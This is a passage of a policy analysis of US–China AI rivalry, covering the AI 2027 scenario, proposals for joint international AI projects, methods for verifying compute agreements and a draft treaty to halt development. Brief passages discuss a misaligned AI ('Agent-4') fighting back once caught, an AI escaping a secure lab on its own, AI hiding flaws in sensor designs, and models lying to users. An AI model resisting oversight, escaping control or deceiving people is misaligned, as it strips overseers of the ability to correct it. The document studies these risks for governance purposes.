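The evidence since then mostly supports the team on compute. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander later put the American advantage at tenfold and growing, above the sevenfold gap that Epoch AI's figures imply. But so far that advantage has given the United States a lead of only a few months.

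In its reply, the team also concedes that if the intelligence explosion does not come until the 2030s, China will be in a strong position because it will have more energy and may be making large numbers of its own chips. The United States could then expect far less from a bargain. In any case, the team would prefer both countries to stop racing and agree on an international framework.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that China would clearly fall behind or that it would suddenly "wake up" to the need to catch up. In the scenario, China's leader starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project replied in its round-up of reactions to *AI 2027* that a fast intelligence explosion would widen a small lead, as Hendrycks and Khoja also argue. That answers the first doubt but not the second, and Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers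 are not aiming for AGI supports Harms on the second.

Harms's two doubts would change the bargain in opposite ways. China could demand something closer to an equal share if it kept pace, but it would probably have a weaker AI and less to bargain with if Beijing never pooled the country's compute.

Harms also thought the story made the Trump administration's AI policy too sensible and predictable. The team pointed to the administration's then-recent decision to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China as a sign that it could take good advice. That example now looks weaker, because by January 2026 Amodei was complaining that American policymakers had largely rejected export controls.

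Another objection is to the plausibility of the slowdown ending. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked why Agent-4 would not realise it had been caught and fight back. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out. Both explanations are possible, but they make the better of the two deals depend on a misaligned AI making a mistake or on people acting faster than it does.

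### How far the dates have moved

When the story came out, the team thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but its median, the date by which it saw an even chance, was later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, and other members' medians ranged into the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

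The forecast dates then slipped further before moving earlier again. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was late 2029, compared with March 2027 in the scenario. By April it was mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) returned to 2027 as the likely year for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers.

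If that is right, the intelligence explosion will come while China is still short of chips. The United States would then have the most bargaining power and, by the scenario's logic, the least interest in a deal. The two governments would have about a year at most to reach one before AI systems took over the research.

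## Building superintelligence in a joint international project

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a joint project, in which several states would run a single development programme, but they reach no agreement. Supporters of the idea hope that if the rivals built superintelligence together, neither would have to fear that the other would get it first.

The proposals differ in who takes part and in what happens to AI development outside the project. Some would give one international body a monopoly on advanced AI. Others would have the United States and China share a laboratory while their own companies kept developing AI. A few would begin with the United States and its allies and invite China later. Such a coalition could settle the rivalry only once China joined, because until then it would be a stronger competitor to China.

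### One laboratory with a monopoly

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single, highly secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP outside the facility and order cloud-computing companies to block them. Members would also track AI chips and refuse to export chips or chip-making equipment to countries that did not join.

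MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and redesign them until researchers could prove them safe. It would build stronger models only after that. Its first products would be scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, which it would check for danger and then give to every member state. If it later built general-purpose systems that people could control, member states might use them and share the profits. The most advanced research would stay with a small, vetted group.

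Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the proposed compute limit, so a ban at that level would now cover models that anyone can download. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the limit with those in similar plans. Tolga Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory would take over training at 10²³ FLOP and could not itself exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* uses levels of risk instead of compute. A joint laboratory would do work too risky for anyone else, and nobody would do the most dangerous work until adequate safeguards existed.

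*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) proposes an international laboratory called GUARD, and a ban on its competitors, as part of a longer plan. Governments would first pass laws meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then set up international institutions to keep rivalry from undermining those laws. After that, scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that people can control. One commenter suggested that GUARD could win over the AI industry by selling shares and subscriptions. Another thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres would not stop people from finding better algorithms.

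Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that their plan could begin with national bans in the United States and a few other countries, which could then turn the bans into a treaty. They do not try to show that the plan is politically feasible.

### A shared laboratory alongside the national ones

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that disarmament would sacrifice too much, because the models that could strengthen an army could also cure diseases and create enormous wealth. Their plan relies on a model being software that costs almost nothing to copy. If the leading country gave its best model to its rival, the rival would catch up immediately. But neither country could be sure that the other was not hiding a better model.

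They would therefore merge a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI with DeepSeek, and give the new laboratory enough money, talent and compute to stay ahead of everyone else. It would build one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version. Each country would also get about half of the compute used to run AI models, since a model is of little use without the chips to run it.

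Washington would find the equal split hard to accept. By Epoch AI's estimates, splitting all of the two countries' AI compute equally would reduce US compute by about 43% and quadruple China's. The plan would also mean abandoning the export controls that Amodei considers essential.

A joint laboratory is also vulnerable to a member country's secret national team, which could start with the laboratory's newest model and improve it. The laboratory might then fall behind that member even while staying ahead of every outsider. The risk would grow once AI could do AI research, because a country could then use its half of the compute to run thousands of automated researchers.

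### A coalition led by the United States

The most detailed design is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries important to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea). It would hire one or more AI companies, pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies could otherwise manage, and eventually build superintelligence.

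Members would need the project's approval for any outside training run above 10²⁷ FLOP and would accept checks that the resulting model could not do much to automate AI research. Countries that did not join but stopped training frontier models would receive a share of the profits, cheap access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that kept training them would lose all AI-related trade.

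Several safeguards would limit American power. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have a kill switch. The project would own the models. If the technology allowed, it would encrypt their weights (the numbers produced by training that make a model work) and give each founder a part of them. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

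China could join, but not as a founder, because Forethought assumes that Washington would not accept it as one. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, leaving 23% for sale. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. Even if China bought every share on sale, the founders' 67% would be just enough to outvote it. China would also have no kill switch and no part of the encrypted weights, so it could not stop the project. The plan is a reasonable way to limit American power over American allies, but it offers China little more security than the deals that Aschenbrenner and Amodei propose.

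The model for this design is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone, but wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. It negotiated an interim agreement with a small group of allies, who signed it in 1964. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, but important decisions also needed some allied support. In return for early control, it promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreement of 1973 capped its share of the votes at 40%.

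Intelsat shows that powerful countries sometimes share control of a valuable technology when they do not have to, but it is much weaker evidence that they would share it with a rival. American officials kept the talks out of the United Nations partly because they feared Soviet delay, and in 1971 the Soviet Union launched a competing network. That did the United States little harm, but a competing superintelligence project could be disastrous. The armed forces also kept their own satellites, and an equivalent exception for military AI would defeat the purpose of a joint project.

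Other coalition plans have the same gap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers", advanced economies other than the two leaders, build frontier models together. That might give those countries more influence, but it would also add another competitor.

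### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

A joint project is most often compared to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the phrase "CERN for AI" to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wanted an international laboratory that would share its results globally. People now use the phrase for very different projects. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* reports that the Simon Institute found the phrase in 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects, with aims that include testing models, strengthening European industry and building frontier AI.

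*Building CERN for AI*, a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would leave ultimate control with European governments and close partners such as Canada. Miles Brundage's proposal is closer to a US–China settlement. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he favours pooling the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has hoped for something similar. Asked at Davos in January 2026 about a pause that every other leading company would join, he said "I think so" and described a long-held dream of scientific collaboration as AGI approached, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

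An article in Science Business, *The European Commission is playing with words*, attributes CERN's success partly to its treaty, its purely public funding, and a governing council with one scientific and one political delegate from each country. A joint AI project could copy all of this and still be much harder to run, because it would face two problems that CERN does not: each country might fear that a rival would use the AI to disarm it, and someone could steal a copy of the system.

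Chinese institutions have also suggested international cooperation on AI, though neither of the proposals described here is to build superintelligence together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites China's July 2025 proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, suggests that the United States and China promote shared ways to classify and assess AI risks.

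### Would pooling remove the motive to race?

The RAND model's prisoner's dilemma shows why a joint project is attractive. In the model, the winner gets 10 points and the loser gets 2. If a joint project split those 12 points equally, each country would get 6 no matter which country's engineers made the breakthrough, so neither would gain by hurrying.

A country could still be tempted to run a secret national project. If that project has a probability s of finishing before the joint one, and hurrying adds 1 point of expected harm, the cheating country can expect 10s + 6(1 − s) − 1 = 5 + 4s points. That is more than 6 once s is above 25%. The joint project makes cheating safer, because the cheater still gets its 6 points if the joint project finishes first.

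If the expected harm from hurrying is 4 points instead of 1, the secret project is worth 2 + 4s, which is at most 6. Joint projects therefore work best between governments that are already very afraid of losing control, but those governments would also find it easiest to agree on a pause.

Even an honest government might keep a national project in reserve. In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht writes that if the best AI gave its owners a decisive advantage, any reasonable country would conclude that it needed its own. Leicht doubts that AI will develop that way, but a government preparing for superintelligence would have to consider the possibility. Suppose that, if the joint project collapsed, having researchers and chips ready would be worth ten times the resources needed to maintain them. The reserve would then be worth keeping whenever the chance of collapse was above 10%. Each country would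 see the other's reserve and become less confident in the joint project, which would make a collapse more likely.

### An inside view, at the price of secrets

Chinese engineers who worked next to American ones would know how fast the project was moving and what it was trying to build. Spies rarely learn that much, so a joint project could prevent some of the false alarms that make MAIM dangerous. But engineers can also take what they learn back to a national project.

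Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between the two countries, because both are supposed to reach the frontier together. Hausenloy and colleagues consider leaks dangerous. They warn, for example, that if a technique for making small models as capable as today's large ones got out, someone could apply it to the largest models and make them far stronger. They would keep the facility off the internet, vet and monitor its scientists, divide the work into compartments, and bar former staff from working on similar projects.

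Those precautions would greatly limit what each government could learn from its own staff inside the project. An engineer confined to one compartment could not tell Beijing what the whole project was doing. Each government could instead appoint a few inspectors with full access, but those inspectors would know the project's most valuable secrets.

A commenter on the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that it might be impossible to stop a multinational project's technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. Forethought accepts that having more participants could make the project harder to secure than a purely American government one, but expects its security to be better than that of private companies.

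According to PYMNTS, a proposal for a joint laboratory models its rules on those of Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses. David Wood, who writes the blog dw2, points out that supposedly secure biological laboratories have a long history of leaks, and that a sufficiently capable AI might escape on its own. A single careful laboratory would avoid the pressure of a race, but a mistake there could still affect everyone.

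### Who would control the finished system?

According to the summary in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar argue in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026) that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice if the intelligence explosion is large enough. They therefore favour a coalition of democracies with temporary rules and firm reassurances for everyone else. Forethought's draft treaty would require permanent rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The Chinese Communist Party would see a world government run by democracies as much like Amodei's "eternal 1991".

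An equal partnership between Washington and Beijing would avoid that problem but could easily stall. If both governments had to approve each step, either could stop the project when it looked dangerous, but either could also delay it to win concessions on an unrelated issue such as Taiwan. If one government could continue without the other's approval, the other would have no protection.

The location of the chips matters as well, because soldiers could seize a data centre and disconnect its kill switch. Splitting the encrypted weights between countries would help, but the chips have to decrypt a model to run it, and a government that controlled the building might find a way to copy the decrypted weights. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both powers. But Singapore could not defend the site against either of them.

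*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes giving an international body most of the world's frontier compute and letting member states restrain it, first through collective off-switches and, in extreme cases, through unilateral intervention. This would build something like MAIM into a treaty. Governments would know much more about the project they might have to attack, but they would still have to decide when to attack and whether they could bear the consequences.

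Control also matters inside the project. Katzke and Futerman worry that a few people with superintelligence could carry out a coup in the United States, and the managers of an international laboratory would have a similar opportunity. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member country. Outside companies with strong AI might check its power, but there would be none if the project had a monopoly.

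### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The closest precedent is an American plan to put nuclear technology under international control. Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards, and license and inspect the rest. The United States would eventually stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had, and share its knowledge.

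The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and accept international control of its nuclear programme before the Americans gave up their bombs. It also could not have used its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls.

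The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. The United States would have kept its nuclear monopoly for an unspecified period, and its scientists would still have known how to build bombs after it dismantled the last one. Inspectors would have seen inside a secretive country badly damaged by war. America's friends had a comfortable majority in the United Nations and would probably have dominated the new authority. Stalin also had an alternative, since the Soviet Union had already begun a crash programme to build its own bomb.

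The commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a proposal that takes the plan as its main inspiration, is too generous in describing it as nearly successful. The Soviet Union was the country whose consent mattered most, and it could still block the plan in the Security Council. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

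A joint AI project would face a similar dispute over who goes first. Washington would want China to open its data centres and stop its large training runs before it received the best American models. Beijing would want the models, or at least the chips, before it gave up the ability to build its own. The two could exchange concessions in small steps, but some could not be reversed, such as China showing inspectors its secret sites or the United States sharing a model that China then copied.

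The United States and China have one advantage over the negotiators of 1946, because neither country has superintelligence yet. The United States would be giving up a lead of some months, whereas in 1946 it would have given up a working weapon. The two countries will lose this advantage if either builds superintelligence before they agree.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, the American study behind Baruch's plan, proposed spreading the international authority's nuclear plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have theirs and would have time to respond while it built bombs. Forethought proposes spreading the project's data centres among the founders partly for the same reason. But a country that seized a data centre with a working superintelligence could start using it the same day, unless the kill switches and encryption worked.

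### Starting in time

Intelsat was set up quickly for an international organisation, but its interim agreement still came two years after the American law that authorised the talks, even though the talks were between allies and Forethought reports that the first satellite was already under contract. A US–China project that took as long would begin at the end of 2028. That could be too late, since the AI Futures Project forecast in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown.

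Forethought proposes that the project hire existing companies to save time, but American companies would then do most of the work, and China would have little reason to feel safer. A new laboratory on neutral ground would be fairer but much slower to build. Forethought thinks political leaders might suddenly become interested if they saw an intelligence explosion coming, and wants a detailed plan ready for that moment. A plan would speed up the drafting, but the two governments would still have to agree on who hosts the chips, who can stop the project, and who gives up what first.

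The joint project could instead follow a halt. Scher and colleagues make a cautious, globally monitored project one of the conditions for ending their treaty, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that everyone outside such a project would stay under the original limits. Wood, on dw2, would also begin with a pause on superintelligence and move to a single global laboratory only if scientists became much better at predicting what new AI systems can do. During the halt, the governments could take years to design the laboratory, provided they could tell that nobody was building superintelligence.

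## What could be verified, and how soon

A government trying to learn whether its rival was building superintelligence would have to find out where the rival's AI chips are, what they are computing, and what the rival's researchers are working on. Chips are the easiest to check because they are physical objects made in a few factories, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes them as easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

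It is harder to tell what the chips are being used for, because the same chips can run an existing model for customers in the morning and train a new one in the afternoon. Research ideas are the hardest to check, because a small team can test a better training method on a few chips.

Three long technical reports, one of them by Scher and Thiergart, review verification methods, and all three assume that a determined state is trying to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper with several RAND co-authors, describes six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates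 several kinds of agreement by whether governments could verify them today and after five years of serious effort.

Several layers are much harder to evade than one. If each of the six layers missed a violation 40% of the time, and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it only 0.4% of the time. But a secret data centre full of older chips would have no taps, sensors or special security features, so only the three layers that rely on people would remain. The chance of all three missing it would be about 6%.

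### Finding the chips

The simplest method is to send inspectors to each declared data centre to count the chips and install cameras, so that nobody can move chips out unnoticed between visits. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately. Inspections would reveal how much compute a country has and how its sites are laid out, which would help an enemy plan an attack, but they need not reveal anything about the models.

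A cheating government would leave some chips undeclared. Scher and Thiergart would look for them by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. Improvements in distributed training also allow many small sites to work together as one large one.

Inspectors at the factories could count every new chip, but chips sold before the deal are a bigger problem, especially those smuggled into China. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Kokotajlo points out that Beijing may not know where all of these chips are. Even if China wanted to comply, it might not be able to prove that it had no covert project.

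Servers could estimate where future chips are by timing their replies. A signal travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within two milliseconds must be within 200 km of it. This would reveal only a rough location and require no site visit. But the chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method.

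Counting chips is useful only while training dangerous AI takes a lot of them. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) warns that once a university-sized computer can train dangerous AI, anyone could hide a few of these computers, and two governments that distrust each other could no longer verify a deal. Alexander expects this to become a pressing problem within a few decades.

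### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors could learn a great deal by reading the code on a data centre's computers. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that such access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. But it would also expose a company's most valuable secrets to a foreign government, so most of the research is about getting the same assurance while revealing less.

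One approach is to audit computing time. The operator records every job, inspectors re-run a random sample to check the record, and the operator shows that too little time is left over for a forbidden project.

The accounts would have to be very accurate. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If 5% of those, or 3.6 million, were unexplained, a cheater could use them to perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100. That is more than it took to train DeepSeek-R1.

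Re-running a job requires the operator's models and data, so it would have to happen in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Harack and colleagues are more optimistic and propose one such facility, plus simple monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres. They think this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. They rate rules about data centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of that effort.

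### Network taps

Auditors also need to know that the operator has not changed its records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Auditors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Auditors could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record.

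Neither country would have to trust a processor that the other had built. Optical splitters would let the operator see everything sent to the inspectors and confirm that it contained only hashes. The device would also rewrite the parts of each message where an operator could hide information, and even out the timing of the messages.

The taps would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but they would not stop the work. They would fail if the operator had an unmonitored connection, so inspectors would have to watch the site. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

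Taps inside a data centre could reveal more, because they would record the data the chips send each other during a job. Researchers would still have to work out how to use those recordings to prove that the chips ran only the declared job.

A simpler option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. A trillion-parameter model produces about two terabytes of data each time it updates its parameters in training. If the slow link carried one gigabit a second, sending that data would take over four hours. The same link could carry answers to customers at about 600,000 words or word fragments a second, so the group could serve a chatbot but would be nearly useless in a large training run.

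A limit on data transfer would reveal almost nothing about the model, and Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing equipment. It would be less effective against training methods that send less data or send it less often.

### What the 2026 tests found

Sensors outside the chip have advanced the most this year. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished between training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training stood out because power use changes briefly whenever the model's parameters update.

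They then tried to disguise training in four ways. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even though it had no examples of the disguise being tested. The fourth, which hid small updates among long stretches of ordinary use, escaped detection in 12–52% of cases until they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power. All four disguises slowed training, by 28–69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach, using a monitor that first recorded the permitted work and then flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, if the operator secretly ran some training while inspectors were making the first recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of a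 problem.

These results are good, but they come from a single chip, and Kimpson used a model thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek-R1. A false alarm every 8.8 hours on each chip would mean about 11,000 an hour in a data centre with 100,000 chips. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but inspectors would need far fewer false alarms or a way to combine the readings.

Measuring how much computing took place is much harder. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone only weakly limit how much work an operator could hide, because the operator can change how much energy each operation uses. The limit became much tighter when inspectors could re-run the declared work under the same conditions. Power sensors would therefore work best alongside the trusted data centre, which nobody has built.

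Chips also measure their own power use, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings to recognise training, with about 98% accuracy according to Kimpson. But the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could falsify them, so the chips would need new protection against tampering. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores timing and memory measurements as signs of activity when inspectors trust neither the chip nor the computer it is in.

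In principle, features built into the chips could provide the best evidence. A chip could refuse to start unapproved software and issue a signed statement of what it had run, without revealing the model. But China would have to trust Nvidia's chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. A hidden flaw could make the statements false or expose the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that existing versions of these features could not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, which include all frontier training.

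Even a perfect detector of training would miss the automated research that leads up to the next model, which is part of an intelligence explosion. On a chip, AI systems that write code and plan experiments run the same kind of computation as a chatbot answering a customer. Scher and Thiergart accept that future rules may have to cover the use of models as well as their training, which would mean monitoring every copy of a model.

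### Keeping the inspectors from spying

A sensor that can recognise training may also pick up information the operator has a right to keep secret. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the design and parameters of AI models, and users' text, from physical signals and other traces of how the hardware ran. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that such signals can reveal encryption keys and that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this. A government that had spent billions of dollars protecting its models would hesitate to let its rival attach sensors to the hardware they run on.

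Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well when they kept only one measurement in 256, which suggests that inspectors could use cruder sensors and avoid the detailed recordings most useful to a spy. Someone would still have to show that the remaining data were harmless. Both governments would also need to inspect the sensors, since either might hide a transmitter in one.

### Learning what researchers are working on

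Sensors can't detect new ideas, so checks on research have to rely mostly on people. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology and governments have used both before, while spying is already under way. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the most ready of their six layers of verification, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

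If each person in a covert project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 300 staff would have a 95% chance of being exposed that year. With 30 staff, the chance would be only 26%. Chinese staff might also be too afraid of the state to report anything, and American staff might face prosecution for revealing secrets. As AI takes over more of the research, covert projects will need fewer people, so whistleblowing will become a weaker check while the danger grows.

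Interviews could also expose trade secrets unrelated to any violation. Whistleblower programmes could limit this risk by accepting only reports of specified violations and keeping those reports from the public. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse the technology.

Kokotajlo proposes a much more open system, in which companies would publish real-time logs of the activity in their research data centres, and rival companies, foreign governments and independent scientists could all check them for dangerous work. An auditor who visits once a month leaves the company unwatched between visits and might mistake dangerous research for harmless safety work. A competitor would have the expertise to notice and a reason to complain. However, the logs would reveal the leading companies' methods, and they would not cover work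 in undeclared laboratories.

A deal might also limit what finished models can do, which would require reliable tests of their abilities. Inspectors would have to confirm that they were testing the same model the company used. Scher and Thiergart think basic tools for this will probably be available soon, but that the science of testing AI is too immature to establish many of the properties governments would care about.

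### Cost and lead time

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial equipment for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10–100 million for a $10 billion centre. Alibaba's AI investment plan alone is more than five times the upper end of the equipment estimate.

Time is a much bigger problem. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready. But Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist, and core work on physical inspection, protection against leaks, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. The one-to-two-year estimate therefore assumes a determined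 effort that has barely begun.

The table shows when each method might be available if a serious effort began in January 2027. Each date is that starting point plus the method's published lead time, and excludes most installation time.

| Method | Estimated lead time | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras, interviews | Almost none | As soon as governments admit inspectors |
| Demonstration network tap | A few months | 2027 |
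| Plan A's monitoring equipment | One to two years | Between January 2028 and January 2029 |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test | By the end of 2028 |
| Verified rules for all data centre computing | A few years, five at most | By the end of 2031 |

In the July interview, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, so a crash programme might have finished the monitoring equipment just in time. But in November, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would be able to replace the best researchers in 2027. If that forecast is right, most of the equipment will come too late to support an agreement made before the intelligence explosion begins.

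AI could speed up the engineering. It might design a better sensor in days, and could search designs for hidden flaws. But factories would still have to make the devices, and workers install them. Each government would also want to know whether its rival's AI had hidden something in the design.

The United States could have verification tools ready sooner by starting work on them before there is a deal. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends a government–industry consortium, shared hardware for testing, prizes, and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify everything it does. Some of this would be useful even if China never agreed to a deal, because the US government could use the same tools to check that American companies follow domestic rules.

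### If the two governments signed a deal in 2027

Inspectors could begin by counting the chips in the largest data centres, installing cameras, and tracking new chips as they leave the factories. They could also interview staff and compare what they learned with satellite images, electricity use and sales records. Together, these checks would give each government a fairly good idea of where most of the other's compute was. Smuggled chips would be the largest gap.

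Inspectors could confirm that a data centre was switched off, which is far easier than checking what a running one is doing. Idle chips use little power, and inspectors could disconnect the cables and seal the rooms. A deal that shut down particular sites would therefore need much less new technology than one that allowed some kinds of research and banned others.

Data centres that served customers would be harder to verify. Keeping the links between groups of chips slow could prevent these data centres from being used for large training runs. Kokotajlo has suggested an American rule that would let companies use no more than 20% of their compute for research and training. He thinks it would be fairly easy to enforce because inspectors would need only a rough idea of what each data centre was doing. A company could still pass off automated researchers as customers, so inspectors would also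 have to check who was using the models.

In 2027 inspectors could not reliably detect a project at a small hidden site or a breakthrough made on a whiteboard, and they could not prove that a busy research data centre was doing only what its operator had declared. The two governments could accept these gaps for a year or two if they had shut down enough of the known compute that any hidden work could progress only slowly. Better verification equipment could become available during the slowdown.

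Friedman would prefer the two governments to start with narrower steps, such as notifying each other of large projects, allowing limited visits to civilian data centres, and agreeing on common tests for dangerous abilities. These steps are more realistic for governments that distrust each other, and most could begin in 2027. But none of them would reveal an intelligence explosion in a data centre that inspectors had no right to enter.

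## A treaty to halt development

A government would need a treaty to gain the right to enter its rival's data centres. Scher and colleagues, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the most detailed draft in November 2025 and have since revised it. Their treaty could halt development for decades, but people could keep using existing AI.

### Why nobody would gain by arriving first

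The draft starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals by hand, and nobody understands those numbers well enough to predict what the model would do in a very different situation. Scher and colleagues add that companies had not managed to stop the models of 2025 from lying to users or helping people who tricked them into breaking their rules, and that doing so should be far easier than controlling a superintelligence.

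If this is right, neither country gains by winning the race, and each does best to hold back regardless of what the other does. A government certain of this would have no reason to cheat. The treaty's inspections and penalties would mostly be for governments, companies and researchers who were not convinced.

Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt, since regulators already guard against disasters that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, though not necessarily a negligible one.

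### A council of two

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the treaty's executive council, and nearly every decision would need the support of both. A technical body under the council would track chips, review training runs and update the rules. Its director-general could tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

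Other countries would have to join the treaty for the halt to last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

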